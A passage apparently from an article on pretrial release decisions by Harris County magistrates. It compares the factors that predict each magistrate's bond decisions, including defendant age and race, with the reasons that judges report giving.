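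The rules raise doubts about how well judges know their own reasons. The defendant's age was an important predictor for all 21 magistrates, and whether the defendant was Black was among the top 15 for 12 of them. The judges whom DeMichele and colleagues interviewed said they looked for criminal records, violence, weapons, injuries and victims' statements. One said he had never thought about racial disparities in pretrial release. These judges and the magistrates worked in different courts, and race may be a proxy for facts missing from the Texas data, so the mismatch doesn't show that anyone was wrong about their own reasons. But Harris County's magistrates have to explain every secured bond in a misdemeanour case, aloud or in writing, so researchers could compare each magistrate's explanations with the facts that best predict that magistrate's decisions.
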